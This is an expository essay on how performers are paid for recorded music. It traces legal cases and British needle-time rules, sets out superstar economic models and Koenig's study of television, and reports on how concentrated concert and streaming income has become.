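Three groups can claim payment for the same recording. The songwriter has a copyright in the composition, meaning the melody and any words. A separate copyright covers the recorded performance. In the United States, the singers and players usually own this second copyright at first, but many sign it over to a record company in return for an advance and a share of the royalties, according to the Congressional Research Service's *On the Radio* (2025). A performers' right, the third claim, pays the people on the record no matter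 who owns the recording. They include featured artists, whose names appear on the record, and session players, whom the company hires for the day and often leaves unnamed.

American songwriters have had a right to payment for public performances since 1897. The American Society of Composers, Authors and Publishers (ASCAP), founded in 1914, collects these payments. A radio station that played a dance record in the 1930s paid for the song but paid the band nothing.

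### Waring and Whiteman go to court

Fred Waring led one of the most popular dance bands in the country. The Ford Motor Company paid his orchestra of about 25 players $13,500 per weekly broadcast, while the Victor record company paid it $250 per recording. Any station could buy the record for 75 cents and offer its advertisers the same band. Mostly IP History's *Fred Waring and the Pennsylvanian Litigation* recounts that Waring stopped recording in 1932 to protect his radio show. Three years later, he and the lawyer Maurice Speiser founded the National Association of Performing Artists with Bing Crosby and other stars, and its members began suing radio stations.

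Waring first sued WDAS, a Philadelphia station that had played a record of his labelled "Not licensed for radio broadcast". Federal copyright law did not cover performances, so he relied on common law, the rules that judges develop from case to case. He won in the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania in *Waring v. WDAS Broadcasting Station, Inc.* (1937). The court held that a performer who adds something of new artistic value to a composition owns that addition, and that the label was a reasonable way to keep the broadcasting right when the disc was sold. It also found that the station was competing unfairly with Waring's band by using the band's own music.

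The decision offered little to ordinary players. The court treated the $13,500 Ford paid as evidence of Waring's artistry. It said the right belonged to the orchestra's company, in which Waring held 98 of the 100 shares, and that no individual player could claim it. One judge, George Maxey, agreed with the result but thought the law should protect an obscure pianist as fully as a famous one. Even he expected the right to be worth little money to a player whose performance was commonplace.

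The victory did not bring in much money either. One Philadelphia station agreed to pay the association $1,000 a year to play its members' records. By Speiser's later account, the association had more than 800 members, so equal shares would have been about $1.25 each. The station then stopped paying. The association sued but dropped the case. In 1939 Waring beat a North Carolina station in federal court. Within three months, North and South Carolina had passed laws cancelling the right.

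The bandleader Paul Whiteman brought a similar case against a radio station in New York. His record company, RCA, joined it to argue that his rights now belonged to RCA. The trial judge ruled for both of them, but the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, reversed the decision in *RCA Mfg. Co. v. Whiteman* (1940). Judge Learned Hand reasoned that copyright is only a power to stop others from copying, and the station had copied nothing. It had played a disc that Whiteman and RCA had made for sale, and any right they had in the performance ended when they sold the disc.

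Hand accepted that the broadcasts were unlawful in Pennsylvania, where listeners could also receive them. But nobody could stop a radio signal at the state line, and he would not forbid the broadcasts everywhere to prevent a wrong in one state. He said any remedy had to come from Congress, and guessed that Congress would refuse. Speiser's allies repeatedly got bills introduced between 1936 and 1947, but none passed.

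### Britain's charge for public playing

British record companies won the right that American bandleaders had failed to get. They had not always wanted it, and in 1909 the Gramophone Company told a government committee that playing records in public was good advertising. The market later collapsed, and Williamson (2014), in *Cooperation and Conflict*, reports that the turnover of the Gramophone Company and its rival Columbia fell by 90 percent in the two years before they merged as EMI in 1931.

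In February 1933 Stephen Carwardine played a record of an overture by Auber in his Bristol restaurant, and the Gramophone Company sued him. The judge ruled that the Copyright Act of 1911 gave the company the sole right to use the record for public performance. EMI and Decca, which dominated the British market, then founded Phonographic Performance Limited (PPL) to sell licences to broadcasters, cafés and dance halls. PPL is a collecting society, which licenses many owners' rights together and divides the income among them.

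The new right belonged to the record companies, so performers had no legal claim on the money. PPL offered them 20 percent of its net revenue anyway. In 1946 it agreed with the Musicians' Union that featured artists would get 20 percent, through their record companies, and that the union would get 10 percent on behalf of session players, rising to 12.5 percent after two years. After the AFM's recording strike of 1942 to 1944, the companies feared a similar strike in Britain.

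### Needle time

PPL's licence also limited how many hours of records the BBC could broadcast each week, an allowance broadcasters called needle time. *Negotiating needletime* (Cloonan, 2016) traces its history through the BBC's files. The first agreement with PPL, in 1935, allowed each station 14 hours a week. After the war the union persuaded PPL to tighten the limit, and the BBC's main allowance fell from 30 hours a week in 1947 to 22 in 1949. It rose to 75 hours in 1964 and 162 by the mid-1980s, when the BBC was paying about £5 million a year.

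The record companies had at first wanted to limit radio play because they thought it reduced sales. By 1950 PPL was telling the BBC and the union that fewer hours would hurt sales, though PPL's members kept disagreeing about this for decades. By the time Radio 1 was on the air, companies employed people to persuade the BBC to play the records that PPL was rationing. The union defended the limits most firmly, and its power came from the threat of a recording strike. In 1970 PPL told a government minister that a strike would put £5 million of exports at risk.

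The union let broadcasters play more records in exchange for jobs for musicians. In return for 47 more hours of records in 1964, the BBC set up a training orchestra for about 65 young players, which lasted from 1966 to 1977. Agreements in 1978 and 1981 committed the BBC to spending set amounts on live musicians. When commercial radio began in 1973, stations could fill half their airtime with records but had to spend at least 3 percent of their advertising income on live music. PPL also required large venues that played records to hire musicians.

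Limits on needle time also frustrated listeners. The BBC opened its pop station, Radio 1, in 1967 to replace the unlicensed "pirate" stations that had played records all day from ships. It did not have enough needle time to do the same, so its house bands performed their own versions of current hits and its disc jockeys talked to fill the gaps. Listeners complained about both. The shortage also led the BBC to commission special recordings from visiting bands, which even opponents of the limits came to value.

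Former union officials told Cloonan that needle time, the limit on broadcasting records, protected work and raised earnings, but he notes that nobody had properly studied its effect on employment. The BBC believed in employing musicians and would have kept some of its orchestras even if there had been no limit. The limit also didn't make those jobs safe. In 1980 the BBC tried to close five of its eleven orchestras, and it kept three of the five only after the musicians went on strike.

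Most of the jobs that needle time protected were for classical players, many of them salaried, so it probably supported part of the middle tier. It lasted about 50 years, while the AFM's national hiring quotas for radio ended after two. British broadcasters needed a licence to play records, and the union could get hiring conditions attached to it. American stations could play records without permission, so the AFM had to rely on strike threats, which the Lea Act restricted in 1946.

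Britain's competition regulator, the Monopolies and Mergers Commission, condemned needle time as anti-competitive in 1988, and the government accepted its report. Broadcasters still had to pay to play records, but PPL could no longer limit how many hours of records they played or make venues hire musicians.

### The Rome Convention

The Rome Convention of 1961, a treaty on the rights of performers, record producers and broadcasters, made payment for broadcasting an international standard, though a weak one. Article 12 requires anyone who broadcasts a commercial record or plays it in public to make a single fair payment to the performers, the record producer or both. A country can therefore comply even if its performers receive nothing. It can also opt out of the article, or refuse payment to foreigners whose own countries do not pay in return.

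Britain signed the treaty, but British performers depended on PPL's voluntary agreement for a share of the payment until 1996, when they gained a legal right to it. Williamson attributes the change to a European directive that required member states to divide the payment between performers and producers. The United States never joined the treaty.

### Digital radio pays and ordinary radio does not

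Congress first protected recordings against unauthorised copying in 1971, after members had introduced at least 19 bills on rights in recordings since 1926. The US Copyright Office recommended a right to be paid when recordings are played in public in 1978 and again in 1991. Congress created such a right in 1995, but only for digital transmissions, such as those by internet, satellite and cable services.

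How performers get paid depends on the kind of service. A service that chooses the music for its listeners, such as satellite radio, needs no permission and pays a rate set by a federal board. Under the Copyright Act, half of this money goes to the owner of the recording, 45 percent to the featured artists, 2.5 percent to session musicians and 2.5 percent to session singers. A service that lets listeners choose each song, such as Spotify, must negotiate with the owner of the recording, and the performers' share depends on their contracts.

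AM and FM stations pay nothing for the recording. The Senate committee behind the 1995 law reasoned that free radio promoted records and did not threaten their sales. The British evidence partly supports this, since record companies worked hard to get their songs on the air. But the money from sales went to the company and the featured artist. Session players on a flat fee gained nothing directly from a hit, so promotion is a poor reason for not paying them.

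Companies that supply digital background music to shops and restaurants are exempt too. In an American restaurant today, such a service would pay no performance fee for the recording that Carwardine had to license for his Bristol customers in 1933.

The American Music Fairness Act would extend the digital right to ordinary radio. It would cap payments from stations with annual revenue below $1.5 million, unless they belong to a larger company. Some would pay as little as $10 a year, according to the Recording Academy's campaign page, *American Music Fairness Act*. Oxenford (2025) points out in *Congressional Hearing on American Music Fairness Act Proposing New Music Royalty* that stations would owe the new royalty on top of their payments to songwriters.

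The House Judiciary Committee approved an earlier version of the bill in December 2022, but the full House never voted on it, as Huppe (2025), the head of the royalty collector SoundExchange, told the Senate. The current bill, introduced in 2025, was still not law in September 2026, according to The Trichordist's *The American Music Fairness Act* (2026). It will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first, which looks very unlikely. In July it had about a dozen co-sponsors, while a bill that broadcasters support, to require AM radios in new cars, had 370, according to ArtistDirect's *Broadcasters Push AM Radio in Cars While Fighting New Royalty Bill* (2026). The broadcasters' association said there had been "no movement" in talks with the record industry.

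The lack of an American radio right also costs American performers money abroad. The Recording Academy, one of the campaigners on the issue, puts the loss at more than $200 million a year. Music groups opposing an EU proposal say it would take away another $300 million a year. *US Coalition Fights to Save $300M in EU Music Royalties* (Houghton, 2026) describes their campaign. A week later, *58 Music Icons Demand Action As $300M US Royalty Cut Looms* (Houghton, 2026) reported that Gene Simmons and 57 other artists had urged Congress to pass the radio bill.

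### How much reached players who were not stars

The British agreement gave session players a larger share than American law does.

| Recipient | PPL's agreement with the union, once fully in force | US digital right |
|---|---|---|
| Record companies or other owners | 67.5% | 50% |
| Featured artists | 20% | 45% |
| Session players and singers | 12.5% | 5% |

When performers are paid for each play, most of the money goes to those on the most popular records. A fixed share for session players gives a little of it to other people on those same records. If a recording earned $1,000 from American satellite radio, its session musicians would share $25. Players who never recorded get nothing, and most of the musicians displaced by recordings had never made one. Williamson notes that when the law first protected records in 1911, few members of the British union had ever been in a recording session.

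The British union got round this problem by keeping the session players' money and spending it on live music. Companies had kept few records of who played on what, so paying individuals would have been difficult in any case. The first payment, in 1951, was about £15,000. By 1987 the union was receiving £1.3 million a year, which implies that featured artists received about £2.1 million and the companies about £7 million. Divided equally, the union's share would have been about £35 for each member. The union paid for concerts and dances, and its grants and loans helped Ronnie Scott's jazz club and two orchestras, the London Symphony and the Royal Philharmonic, when they were close to shutting down. Williamson concludes that this saved jobs at various points, though he does not say how many.

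The competition regulator ended this use of the money too, ruling that PPL should pay each performer for the recordings they had played on. PPL's payments to companies and performers later grew, reaching £161.2 million in 2014 by the figure Cloonan cites, but none of the session players' share now goes to the union's fund for live work.

The change set recording musicians against their union, as a similar dispute had in the United States in the 1950s. Between 1994 and 1996 the union paid out nearly £12 million that had built up since 1989. Several musicians sometimes claimed to have played the same part on a famous record from the 1960s or 1970s, and the union had to settle some claims partly by guesswork. Freddie Staff, a session trumpeter, took legal action to see the union's accounts. Williamson found no evidence of wrongdoing, but in 2000 the union's general secretary lost his post to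 a challenger who accused the union of funding itself with money meant to compensate musicians for lost work.

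## Television and the economics of superstars

Payments for each play favour the most popular performers, and the technology itself can too. In *The Economics of Superstars* (1981), the economist Sherwin Rosen explained how a new technology can make a few performers much richer while others of nearly equal ability lose their work. Economists call this the superstar effect.

The best test of Rosen's theory concerns television in the 1940s and 1950s. The US census first recorded wages in 1940, which was too late to show how sound film had affected theatre musicians' pay but early enough to compare entertainers' pay before and after television.

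### Rosen's two conditions

Rosen's theory applies when one performer can serve many customers at little extra cost and customers find less talented performers a poor substitute for more talented ones. Records meet the first condition because the singer performs once no matter how many copies she sells.

Poor substitution matters because it stops customers from making up for low quality with quantity. If two slow typists can do the work of one fast typist, no employer will pay the fast one more than the other two together. But in the American Economic Association's *Testing the "superstar hypothesis"* (2023), the economist Felix Koenig says that two mediocre comedians are much less rewarding to listen to than one good show.

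An invented example shows how the two conditions work together. Ten towns have 1,000 listeners each, and every listener pays a local singer $1, so each singer earns $1,000. Then recordings go on sale at 20 cents, and the best of the ten singers wins 80 percent of all listeners. For simplicity, copies cost nothing to make and she keeps the whole price.

| | Before recordings | After recordings |
|---|---|---|
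| Singers with work | 10 | 3 |
| Best singer's income | $1,000 | $1,600 |
| Income of each other working singer | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| All singers' income | $10,000 | $3,600 |
| Best singer's share of that income | 10% | 44% |

The 2,000 people who still pay $1 for live music can support two local singers, who now have to travel because each town has only 200 such listeners. The other seven leave the profession. The star's audience is eight times as large as before, but her income rises by only 60 percent. Her share of all singers' income more than quadruples, mainly because the other singers together earn much less.

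The 8,000 listeners who buy recordings save $6,400 in total, exactly as much as the singers lose, and they hear a better singer. In this example, they spend the savings on something else. If they spent the money on extra concerts, more of the local singers would stay in business.

Competition from the second-best singer, who can also make recordings, limits what the star can charge. Adler (2005), in *Stardom and Talent*, explains how the economists Lex Borghans and Loek Groot used this point to object to Rosen. Suppose there are two listeners, who would each pay $2 to hear the better of two singers and $1 to hear the other. Without recordings, each singer performs for one listener, and they earn $2 and $1. Once copies cost nothing, the better singer could try to sell to both listeners at $1.50, but her rival could win them over by charging 25 cents. The most she can safely charge is $1, the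 extra amount each listener would pay to hear her instead of her rival. She therefore earns $2, the same as before, while her rival earns nothing.

In a large market, a small difference in talent can produce a large difference in income. In the ten towns, listeners might pay only 20 cents extra to hear the best singer instead of the second-best, but 20 cents from 8,000 people is more than $1 from 1,000.

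Adler notes that in Rosen's theory, stars are both extremely popular and extremely rich only when they are better than their rivals by neither too little nor too much. If several singers were equally good, competition would push the price down to the cost of the recording, and the star would be famous but poor. If one singer were far better than the others, she might do best by charging a high price and selling to only some of the listeners.

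### Stars who are no better than their rivals

Moshe Adler proposed a different explanation in 1985. He argued that many artists are good enough to be stars, and that listeners choose among them partly to share the experience with other people. The more someone knows about a kind of music, the more they enjoy it. People build up this knowledge, which economists call consumption capital, by listening, talking to friends and reading about the artist. Friends and articles to learn from are easier to find when the artist is already popular.

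Chance may give one of several equally good singers a few more listeners than the others. Other listeners then switch to her because she is better known, and her lead grows. Singers can also buy an early lead through publicity or by paying disc jockeys to play their records. An equally talented newcomer cannot easily win over the star's audience by charging less, because listeners who switched would lose the pleasure of following someone their friends also know. The star may also sound better to them because her music is more familiar.

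Borghans and Groot object that if many artists could become the star, each would spend money on promotion, which would reduce the winner's net earnings. Adler replies that an artist with a small chance of winning will spend little, so the winner will still be rich. That answers the objection about the winner's income, but the losers' many small sums could still add up to a lot of waste.

The evidence that Adler reviews does not settle the dispute:

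- William Hamlen measured the harmonic quality of singers' voices and found that better voices sold more records, but that voices differed far more than sales did. Rosen's theory predicts the opposite. Another economist, Günther Schulze, doubts that harmonic quality is the right measure of talent in rock or folk music.
- Kee Chung and Raymond Cox found that success in the record market followed the pattern one would expect if each sale made the next more likely. Schulze points out that listeners who simply recognised talent could produce the same pattern.
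- Victor Ginsburgh and Jan van Ours studied the Queen Elisabeth piano competition, which decides by lot the order in which the pianists play. The order affected who did well, and those who did well had more successful careers afterwards.

The piano study is the strongest evidence that luck matters, because the pianists' talent cannot have affected the draw. It doesn't prove that listeners wanted a shared favourite, since a prize may also bring a young pianist better engagements and more practice in front of audiences.

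In both theories, seven of the ten local singers lose their living, but the theories differ on how much the public gains. In Rosen's account, listeners replace weaker singers with a stronger one. In Adler's, the seven may have been just as good, and listeners gain lower prices and a shared culture but no better singing. Adler adds that artists enjoy practising their art, and that nobody else receives the satisfaction they lose when they have to stop.

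Adler suggests a tax that would spread audiences more widely. In the ten towns, the government would tax every recording but give each singer 1,000 certificates, each refunding one buyer's tax. Once the most popular singer had no certificates left, most listeners would choose someone who still had some. Listeners would still decide who succeeded, but all ten singers could find an audience. Adler does not estimate whether the benefit to artists would justify the loss to listeners.

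Very unequal incomes can also arise without recordings. In *A Competitive Model of (Super)Stars*, Perri (2005) considers concerts, where a performer cannot serve the whole market and each extra concert costs more than the last. If one performer is twice as good as another, she can charge twice as much, and the higher price leads her to give more concerts. If total costs rise with the square of the number of concerts, she gives twice as many and takes in four times as much money. Stars in this model must be much better than ordinary performers to take a large share of the market's revenue, which Rosen's theory does not require. But the model shows that a few performers' high earnings do not prove that a technology caused them. A good test must compare places that received the technology with places that did not.

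### A model with four predictions

Koenig (2023), in *Technical Change and Superstar Effects*, made that comparison for television. He began with a model that other economists had used to explain the pay of chief executives. In his version, theatres of different sizes hire actors of different talent. The best actor works in the largest theatre, because talent is worth more when more people see it. A theatre's revenue is

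*Y* = *π*(*st*)^(1/*φ*)

where *s* is the theatre's size, *t* is the actor's talent and *π* is the price of entertainment. The remaining term, *φ*, measures how hard it is to produce on a large scale. A technology that makes it cheaper for one worker to serve many more customers lowers *φ*. Koenig calls this scale-related technical change.

The model assumes that a few theatres are very large and a few actors very talented, with most far below them. Theatres compete for actors, so a slightly better actor earns more by exactly the amount he adds to revenue. Adding up these steps gives the wage of an actor who ranks at the top share *p* of the profession, where *p* is 0.01 for someone at the edge of the top 1 percent:

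*w*(*p*) = [*πβ*/(*α* + *β*)] × *p*^(−(*α* + *β*)/*φ*)

Here *α* and *β* measure how widely theatre sizes and talents vary. When *φ* falls, the exponent becomes more negative, and wages near the top rise relative to the rest. Stars can also now supply much more entertainment, so the price *π* falls, which lowers everyone's wage by the same proportion.

To illustrate the combined effect with invented numbers, suppose the term in square brackets starts at $1,000 and the exponent at −0.5. A new technology then halves *φ*, which changes the exponent to −1, and *π* falls by three-quarters.

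| Actor's position | Wage before | Wage after |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest paid | $1,000 | $250 |
| Edge of the top 25% | $2,000 | $1,000 |
| Edge of the top 1% | $10,000 | $25,000 |
| Edge of the top 0.01% | $100,000 | $2,500,000 |

Nobody's talent has changed, and the order of the actors is the same. The model makes four predictions about such a technology:

- More entertainers reach very high incomes.
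- Gains increase with rank, so that the very best pull away even from other stars.
- The number of mid-paid jobs falls.
- Total employment falls, because some entertainers can now earn more in another occupation.

The predictions about mid-paid jobs and employment hold only if people do not buy much more entertainment when it becomes cheaper. Otherwise demand could grow enough to keep the lesser performers in work. Cheap silent films had drawn so many people into theatres that musicians' jobs there multiplied.

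Economists more often attribute rising inequality to new technology that raises the demand for skilled workers. The standard version of that theory divides workers into two groups, skilled and unskilled, so it does little to explain why the top 1 percent would pull away from the next 4 percent. It also does not easily explain why technology would reduce real wages and employment. The superstar model predicts both the widening gap at the top and the fall in wages and employment.

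### How television reached one city at a time

Before television, the largest live shows in an American labour market had an average audience of 1,165, according to Koenig's count of theatre seats from a 1921 guide. The median television station could reach about 75,000 households. *The rise of TV shows how technological change can lead to superstar wages* (König, 2020), his article for general readers, compares a new station to a giant local theatre with room for the entire population.

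Early television stations made most of their programmes live and locally, because there were few good links for sending pictures between cities, recordings of shows looked poor, and federal rules required a station to have its main studio in the community it served. As a result, a new station gave local performers a much larger audience without doing the same for performers elsewhere. Sixty-two stations were operating in about 35 labour markets in 1949.

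The timing of each station's launch is also useful for research. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licensed stations, ranked places by fixed characteristics such as population and distance from the nearest transmitter, so a sudden boom in a city's nightclubs would not have brought it a station sooner. If stations had instead opened wherever the entertainment business was booming, top pay might have risen there even without television.

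Koenig divided the mainland United States into 722 local labour markets, each made up of a town or city and the area its workers commuted from. He used the censuses of 1940, 1950, 1960 and 1970 to follow five occupations: musicians, actors, dancers, athletes and other entertainers. He left out music and dance teachers, whom the census had counted with performers.

His method was difference-in-differences, which compares the change over time in places that gained a station with the change in places that did not. Suppose that the share of highly paid entertainers rose from 4 to 9 percent in cities with a new station and from 4 to 5 percent elsewhere. The method would attribute 4 points of the 5-point rise to television. In the study, the calculation is

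outcome = *α* + *δ* + *γX* + *β* × (number of local stations) + error

In this equation, *α* allows for lasting differences between labour markets, and *δ* for nationwide changes in each occupation. *X* covers other local differences, such as how suitable a place was for making films. *β* is the estimated effect of one more local station.

### Pay at the top, in the middle and at the bottom

A local television station roughly doubled the share of entertainers who ranked in the top 1 percent of all US earners, from about 4 percent to about 8 percent. In the 1950 census, an income of $8,050 a year was enough to reach the top 1 percent, about 1.8 times what a radio staff musician earned on average in 1949.

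The share of entertainers who were highly paid could have risen without any new stars if poorly paid entertainers had left, so Koenig divided by a fixed number of entertainers. When he used the local population instead, the number of highly paid entertainers per capita rose by 133 percent.

The effect was very different further down the pay scale.

| Entertainers' place among all US earners | Effect of a local station on their number |
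|---|---|
| Top 1% | Roughly doubled |
| 95th to 99th percentile | Rose by about 50%, but the true effect could be zero |
| 90th to 95th percentile | Rose slightly |
| 25th to 90th percentile | Fell in every band |
| Below the 25th percentile | Rose |

In places with a new television station, the number of very well-paid and very poorly paid entertainers grew while the middle tier shrank. In a February 2021 draft, Koenig put the fall between the 75th and 90th percentiles of pay at about 50 percent. Entertainers in this range earned more than most Americans but were not stars, much like the organists and orchestra players who once had steady jobs in theatres. The study therefore provides the evidence on pay that union and census counts could not.

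Income also became more unequal among the best-paid entertainers. A station raised the top 10 percent's share of entertainers' income by about a quarter and the top 1 percent's share by 57 percent, and it almost doubled the top 0.1 percent's share. These figures are less certain than the counts of people in each pay band, because the census did not record the highest wages exactly and Koenig had to estimate them from the usual shape of income distributions.

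Pay at the edge of the top 1 percent of entertainers rose by about 20 percent, with a plausible range of 5 to 35 percent. As in the example of the ten towns, performers' incomes rose much less than their audiences did.

To measure the effect on employment, Koenig compared places that could receive a television signal with places that could not. Signals reached far beyond the city where a station made its programmes, so many towns gained new competition for their entertainers without gaining any television jobs. Employment of entertainers fell by about 13 percent where a signal was available, though the true fall could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 25 percent. Adjusting for differences in age, sex, race and population density lowers the estimate to 11 percent, which just misses the usual standard of statistical significance.

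Even at the top of that range, the loss is far smaller than what theatre musicians suffered after sound film arrived. Television gave people a reason to stay at home, but clubs and theatres that kept their audiences still needed performers. Sound film let cinemas keep their audiences without employing musicians.

County fairs provide some evidence that television took customers away from live shows. Koenig collected records for more than 4,000 fairs from 1946 to 1957 and found that attendance and spending fell by about 5 percent where television was available, though this average estimate is imprecise. Spending on grandstand shows, which resembled television programmes, fell substantially, but spending on rides and sweets held up.

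### Checks against other explanations

In 1948 the FCC found that it had miscalculated how far television signals travelled. Neighbouring stations were interfering with each other, so the FCC stopped issuing licences for four years while it reviewed the problem, and cities that had been next in line had to wait.

The cities with blocked stations make a good comparison because the FCC had been about to give them stations for the same reasons as the other cities. If some other local change had raised top pay elsewhere, it should have done so in these cities too. Koenig found no such rise before, during or after the planned launches. Employment also did not fall in the places the blocked stations' signals would have reached, though that estimate has a wide margin of error.

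He also looked at doctors, engineers, managers and other well-paid workers in the cities that got stations. Television did not change how they earned their living, and a new station had no clear effect on how many of them reached the top 1 percent. A general boom in high incomes therefore cannot explain the entertainers' gains.

The strongest confirmation came from the decline of local television production. In 1956 Ampex demonstrated a videotape recorder that made recorded programmes look almost as good as live ones. Stations immediately ordered more than 70 machines, and production soon concentrated in Los Angeles and New York. By the 1970 census, the number of highly paid entertainers in the other cities with early stations was no higher, relative to places without early stations, than it had been before television. Local stars lost their advantage once stations everywhere could show the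 same national stars.

The organist Korla Pandit lived through both changes. He had his own music programme on the Los Angeles station KTLA, where he wore a jewelled turban and pretended to be Indian. Readers of a local television magazine voted him "the local personality most deserving of national recognition". He never became a national star, and by the 1960s he was reportedly giving piano lessons and playing everywhere from concert halls to shopping mall openings.

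Some of the effect may come from successful entertainers moving to cities with stations. Koenig uses census data on recent moves to calculate that migration could account for at most a quarter of it.

Television also hired people who were already successful. Koenig matched 59 of the stars listed in a 1949 yearbook to their 1940 census records. After he adjusted for age, education and sex, about 60 percent had been in the top tenth of earners in 1940, and fewer than 5 percent had been in the bottom tenth. He takes this as evidence that television rewarded the same talents as the stage. But the finding also fits Adler's theory, which predicts that stations would hire performers the public already knew. The study shows that a technology with a larger reach concentrated income at the top, but it doesn't show whether the top earners were the most talented.

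### Who kept the extra money

Top pay rose sharply only where stations had to compete for performers. In labour markets with a single station, Koenig found almost no increase in the share of entertainers who reached the top 1 percent. Results were similar in cities where the licensing freeze had kept out a second station. In markets with several stations, the share rose by nearly 10 percentage points, though this estimate has a wide margin of error.

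A large audience may not make a performer rich if only one company can provide it, because that company can keep most of the extra revenue. Koenig estimated in his February 2021 draft that, even averaged across all markets, stars received only about a fifth of the additional revenue from their shows. Later versions of the study omit that estimate.

In the same draft, Koenig claimed that larger audiences could explain about two-thirds of the growth in top entertainers' pay between 1939 and 2010, but he made an arithmetic mistake. He had estimated that pay rises by about 0.17 percent when an audience grows by 1 percent. He multiplied a 200-fold increase in audiences by 0.17 and concluded that pay should have risen 34-fold. But the estimate has to be used as an exponent, and 200 to the power of 0.17 is only about 2.5. Top pay actually rose about 50-fold, so by this method audience growth explains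 a much smaller part of the increase. Koenig also dropped this calculation from the later version, and the main results do not depend on it.

### From television back to records

The study's results for television may not fully apply to records. Records, radio and sound film had already changed the market for entertainers by 1940, so the study measures only what television added. Early television also created stars city by city, whereas a hit record could sell across the country from the start. Records probably created fewer local stars and more national ones, as television did after videotape. Comparing cities cannot measure that kind of concentration, because the few stars live in one or two places but compete with performers everywhere.

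The data have other weaknesses as evidence about musicians. The results combine five occupations, and musicians may have done better or worse than actors or athletes. The pay figures cover only wages, because the census did not consistently record business income, so they miss much of what self-employed performers earned. The study covers 722 labour markets, but only about 35 had stations in 1949, and only one census fell in the years when most programmes were local.

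Superstar effects are also weaker where one worker can easily replace another. In a 2020 article, König expects smaller effects in occupations whose skills people can learn. Even within music, the theory fits singers and bandleaders better than their backing musicians. Record buyers wanted Sinatra in particular, but a company that lost one session trumpeter could usually hire another, which helps explain session players' flat fees. The theory also depends on the new technology carrying a human performer's work to more people, which may not be true of generative AI.

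## Who earned from music in the download and streaming years

From about 2000, listeners could copy songs over the internet without paying. Many later bought downloads, and then subscribed to streaming services such as Spotify. Income from recordings fell sharply, then partly recovered. *Music Creators' Earnings in the Digital Era*, a 2021 study by Hesmondhalgh, Osborne and colleagues for the UK Intellectual Property Office, estimates what featured artists and studio producers earned from British record sales. At 2019 prices, their earnings fell from about £348 million from discs in 2000 to £205 million from discs, downloads and streams combined in 2019. Record companies' income fell by a larger proportion, about half.

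Concerts mattered more to performers than records did. *Rockonomics* (Connolly and Krueger, 2005) reports that the 35 highest-earning acts that toured in 2002 made 7.5 times as much from touring as from records. The economist Alan Krueger therefore used ticket sales to measure how unequal the music business had become.

### The top 1 percent of concert acts

Krueger's data came from Pollstar, a trade magazine that collects reports from venue managers. The American figures below are from his paper with Marie Connolly, and the worldwide ones are from Krueger (2018), in *The Economics of the International Live Music Business*.

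| Concerts | Top 1% of acts' share of revenue | Top 5% of acts' share |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 1982 | 26% | 62% |
| United States, 2003 | 56% | 84% |
| Worldwide, 1987 | 40% | 75% |
| Worldwide, 2017 | 60% | 85% |

Worldwide figures show a rise from 40 to 60 percent over thirty years. The larger rise that people often quote, from 26 to 60 percent, compares an American figure with a worldwide one. Krueger makes this comparison himself in *Scaling peaks*, an extract from his 2019 book.

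Connolly and Krueger also measured how quickly revenue fell from one act to the next in 2003, using the equation

log(revenue) = *a* − *b* × log(rank)

They estimated *b* at about 2.2, which implies that the act ranked 200th took in only about a fifth as much as the act ranked 100th.

Part of the rise in the top 1 percent's share may come from changes in the data's coverage. Pollstar's data included far more concerts as the 1980s went on, and big acts were the most likely to be included from the start. If a list grows from 1,000 acts to 3,000 and the newcomers earn very little, the top 1 percent grows from 10 acts to 30, so its share jumps even if nobody's income has changed. Econlib (2007) also suggests that the data may have left out small acts. This problem probably exaggerates the increase in the 1980s the most.

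Krueger's main explanation was the superstar effect. Like Adler, he said that popularity spreads among friends. In a 2013 speech reported in *Rock, Economics and Rebuilding the Middle Class* (Pathe, 2013), he also blamed globalization and the weakening of customs that had once spread income more evenly.

He tested the superstar explanation by measuring the length of each act's entry in a rock encyclopedia, in millimetres. Acts with longer entries earned more, and their advantage grew over time, but it did not grow when ticket prices rose sharply after 1996.

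Krueger favored an explanation for rising concert ticket prices that he called the Bowie theory, after the singer David Bowie, who predicted that musicians would have to live by touring. According to this theory, bands had kept tickets cheap because a full hall helped sell records, and they had less reason to do so once fans began to copy records for free. Between 1996 and 2003, ticket prices rose 99 percent for rock and pop but only 20 percent for jazz, whose fans downloaded much less. Connolly and Krueger still considered the cause an open question.

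### The long tail

Chris Anderson, then an editor at Wired magazine, made the more hopeful prediction in his book *The Long Tail* that sales would shift from a few hits to a "long tail" of lesser-known artists. A record shop has room only for discs that sell well, but an online store can list everything at almost no cost. Anderson expected customers to use the wider choice to find music that suited them better.

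Krueger concluded in 2019 that this had not happened and that "the middle has dropped out of music". But his concert figures are a poor test because a concert hall, like a record shop, has limited room. Streaming is closer to what Anderson had in mind.

Hesmondhalgh and colleagues bought data on all UK streams for four weeks of each October from 2014 to 2020. The top 1 percent of artists took 78 to 80 percent of streams throughout, and the top 0.1 percent took 39 to 43 percent. In October 2020, more than three-quarters of the 424,073 artists with any streams had fewer than 1,000. Artists outside the top 1 percent averaged about 68,000 UK streams a year. At the study's rate of 0.8 pence a stream, that is about £545 a year, shared among record companies, publishers, performers and songwriters.

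These percentages don't show that the number of artists almost doubled over the period. The top 1 percent contained 2,182 artists in 2014 and 4,241 in 2020, so roughly twice as many artists shared the same proportion of streams. The number of artists with at least a million streams in the four weeks rose from 190 to 1,723, slightly faster than streaming itself. *Music and streaming* (2022), a study by Britain's Competition and Markets Authority, cites an industry estimate that the 100 most popular tracks had 10.3 percent of UK streams in 2016 and 4.4 percent in 2021.

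Anderson was therefore right that far more artists would find some listeners, and the number of successful artists also grew. But almost none of the money went to artists in the long tail. Hesmondhalgh and colleagues could not get comparable figures for CD sales, so it is unclear whether those were more or less concentrated.

New artists also had to compete with old recordings. Among the most popular 0.1 percent of tracks, new releases and music more than a year old got about the same number of streams in 2015. By 2020, new releases got less than half as many as the older music. Streaming services keep a singer's album available indefinitely, whereas a record shop might have stopped stocking it after a few years.

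### How streaming services divide the money

Most streaming services pay rights holders according to their share of all plays. Each month, Spotify calculates the fraction of a country's streams that belonged to each rights holder, often a record company, and pays them that fraction of the money set aside for music there (ABC News, *You use Spotify to listen to music*).

Many musicians would prefer a "user-centric" system, which divides each subscriber's money only among the artists they played. In an invented example, two subscribers each contribute £7 to the money for music. One plays a pop star 90 times in a month, and the other plays a folk trio 10 times.

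| | Payment by share of all plays | Payment by each listener's own plays |
|---|---|---|
| Pop star | £12.60 | £7.00 |
| Folk trio | £1.40 | £7.00 |

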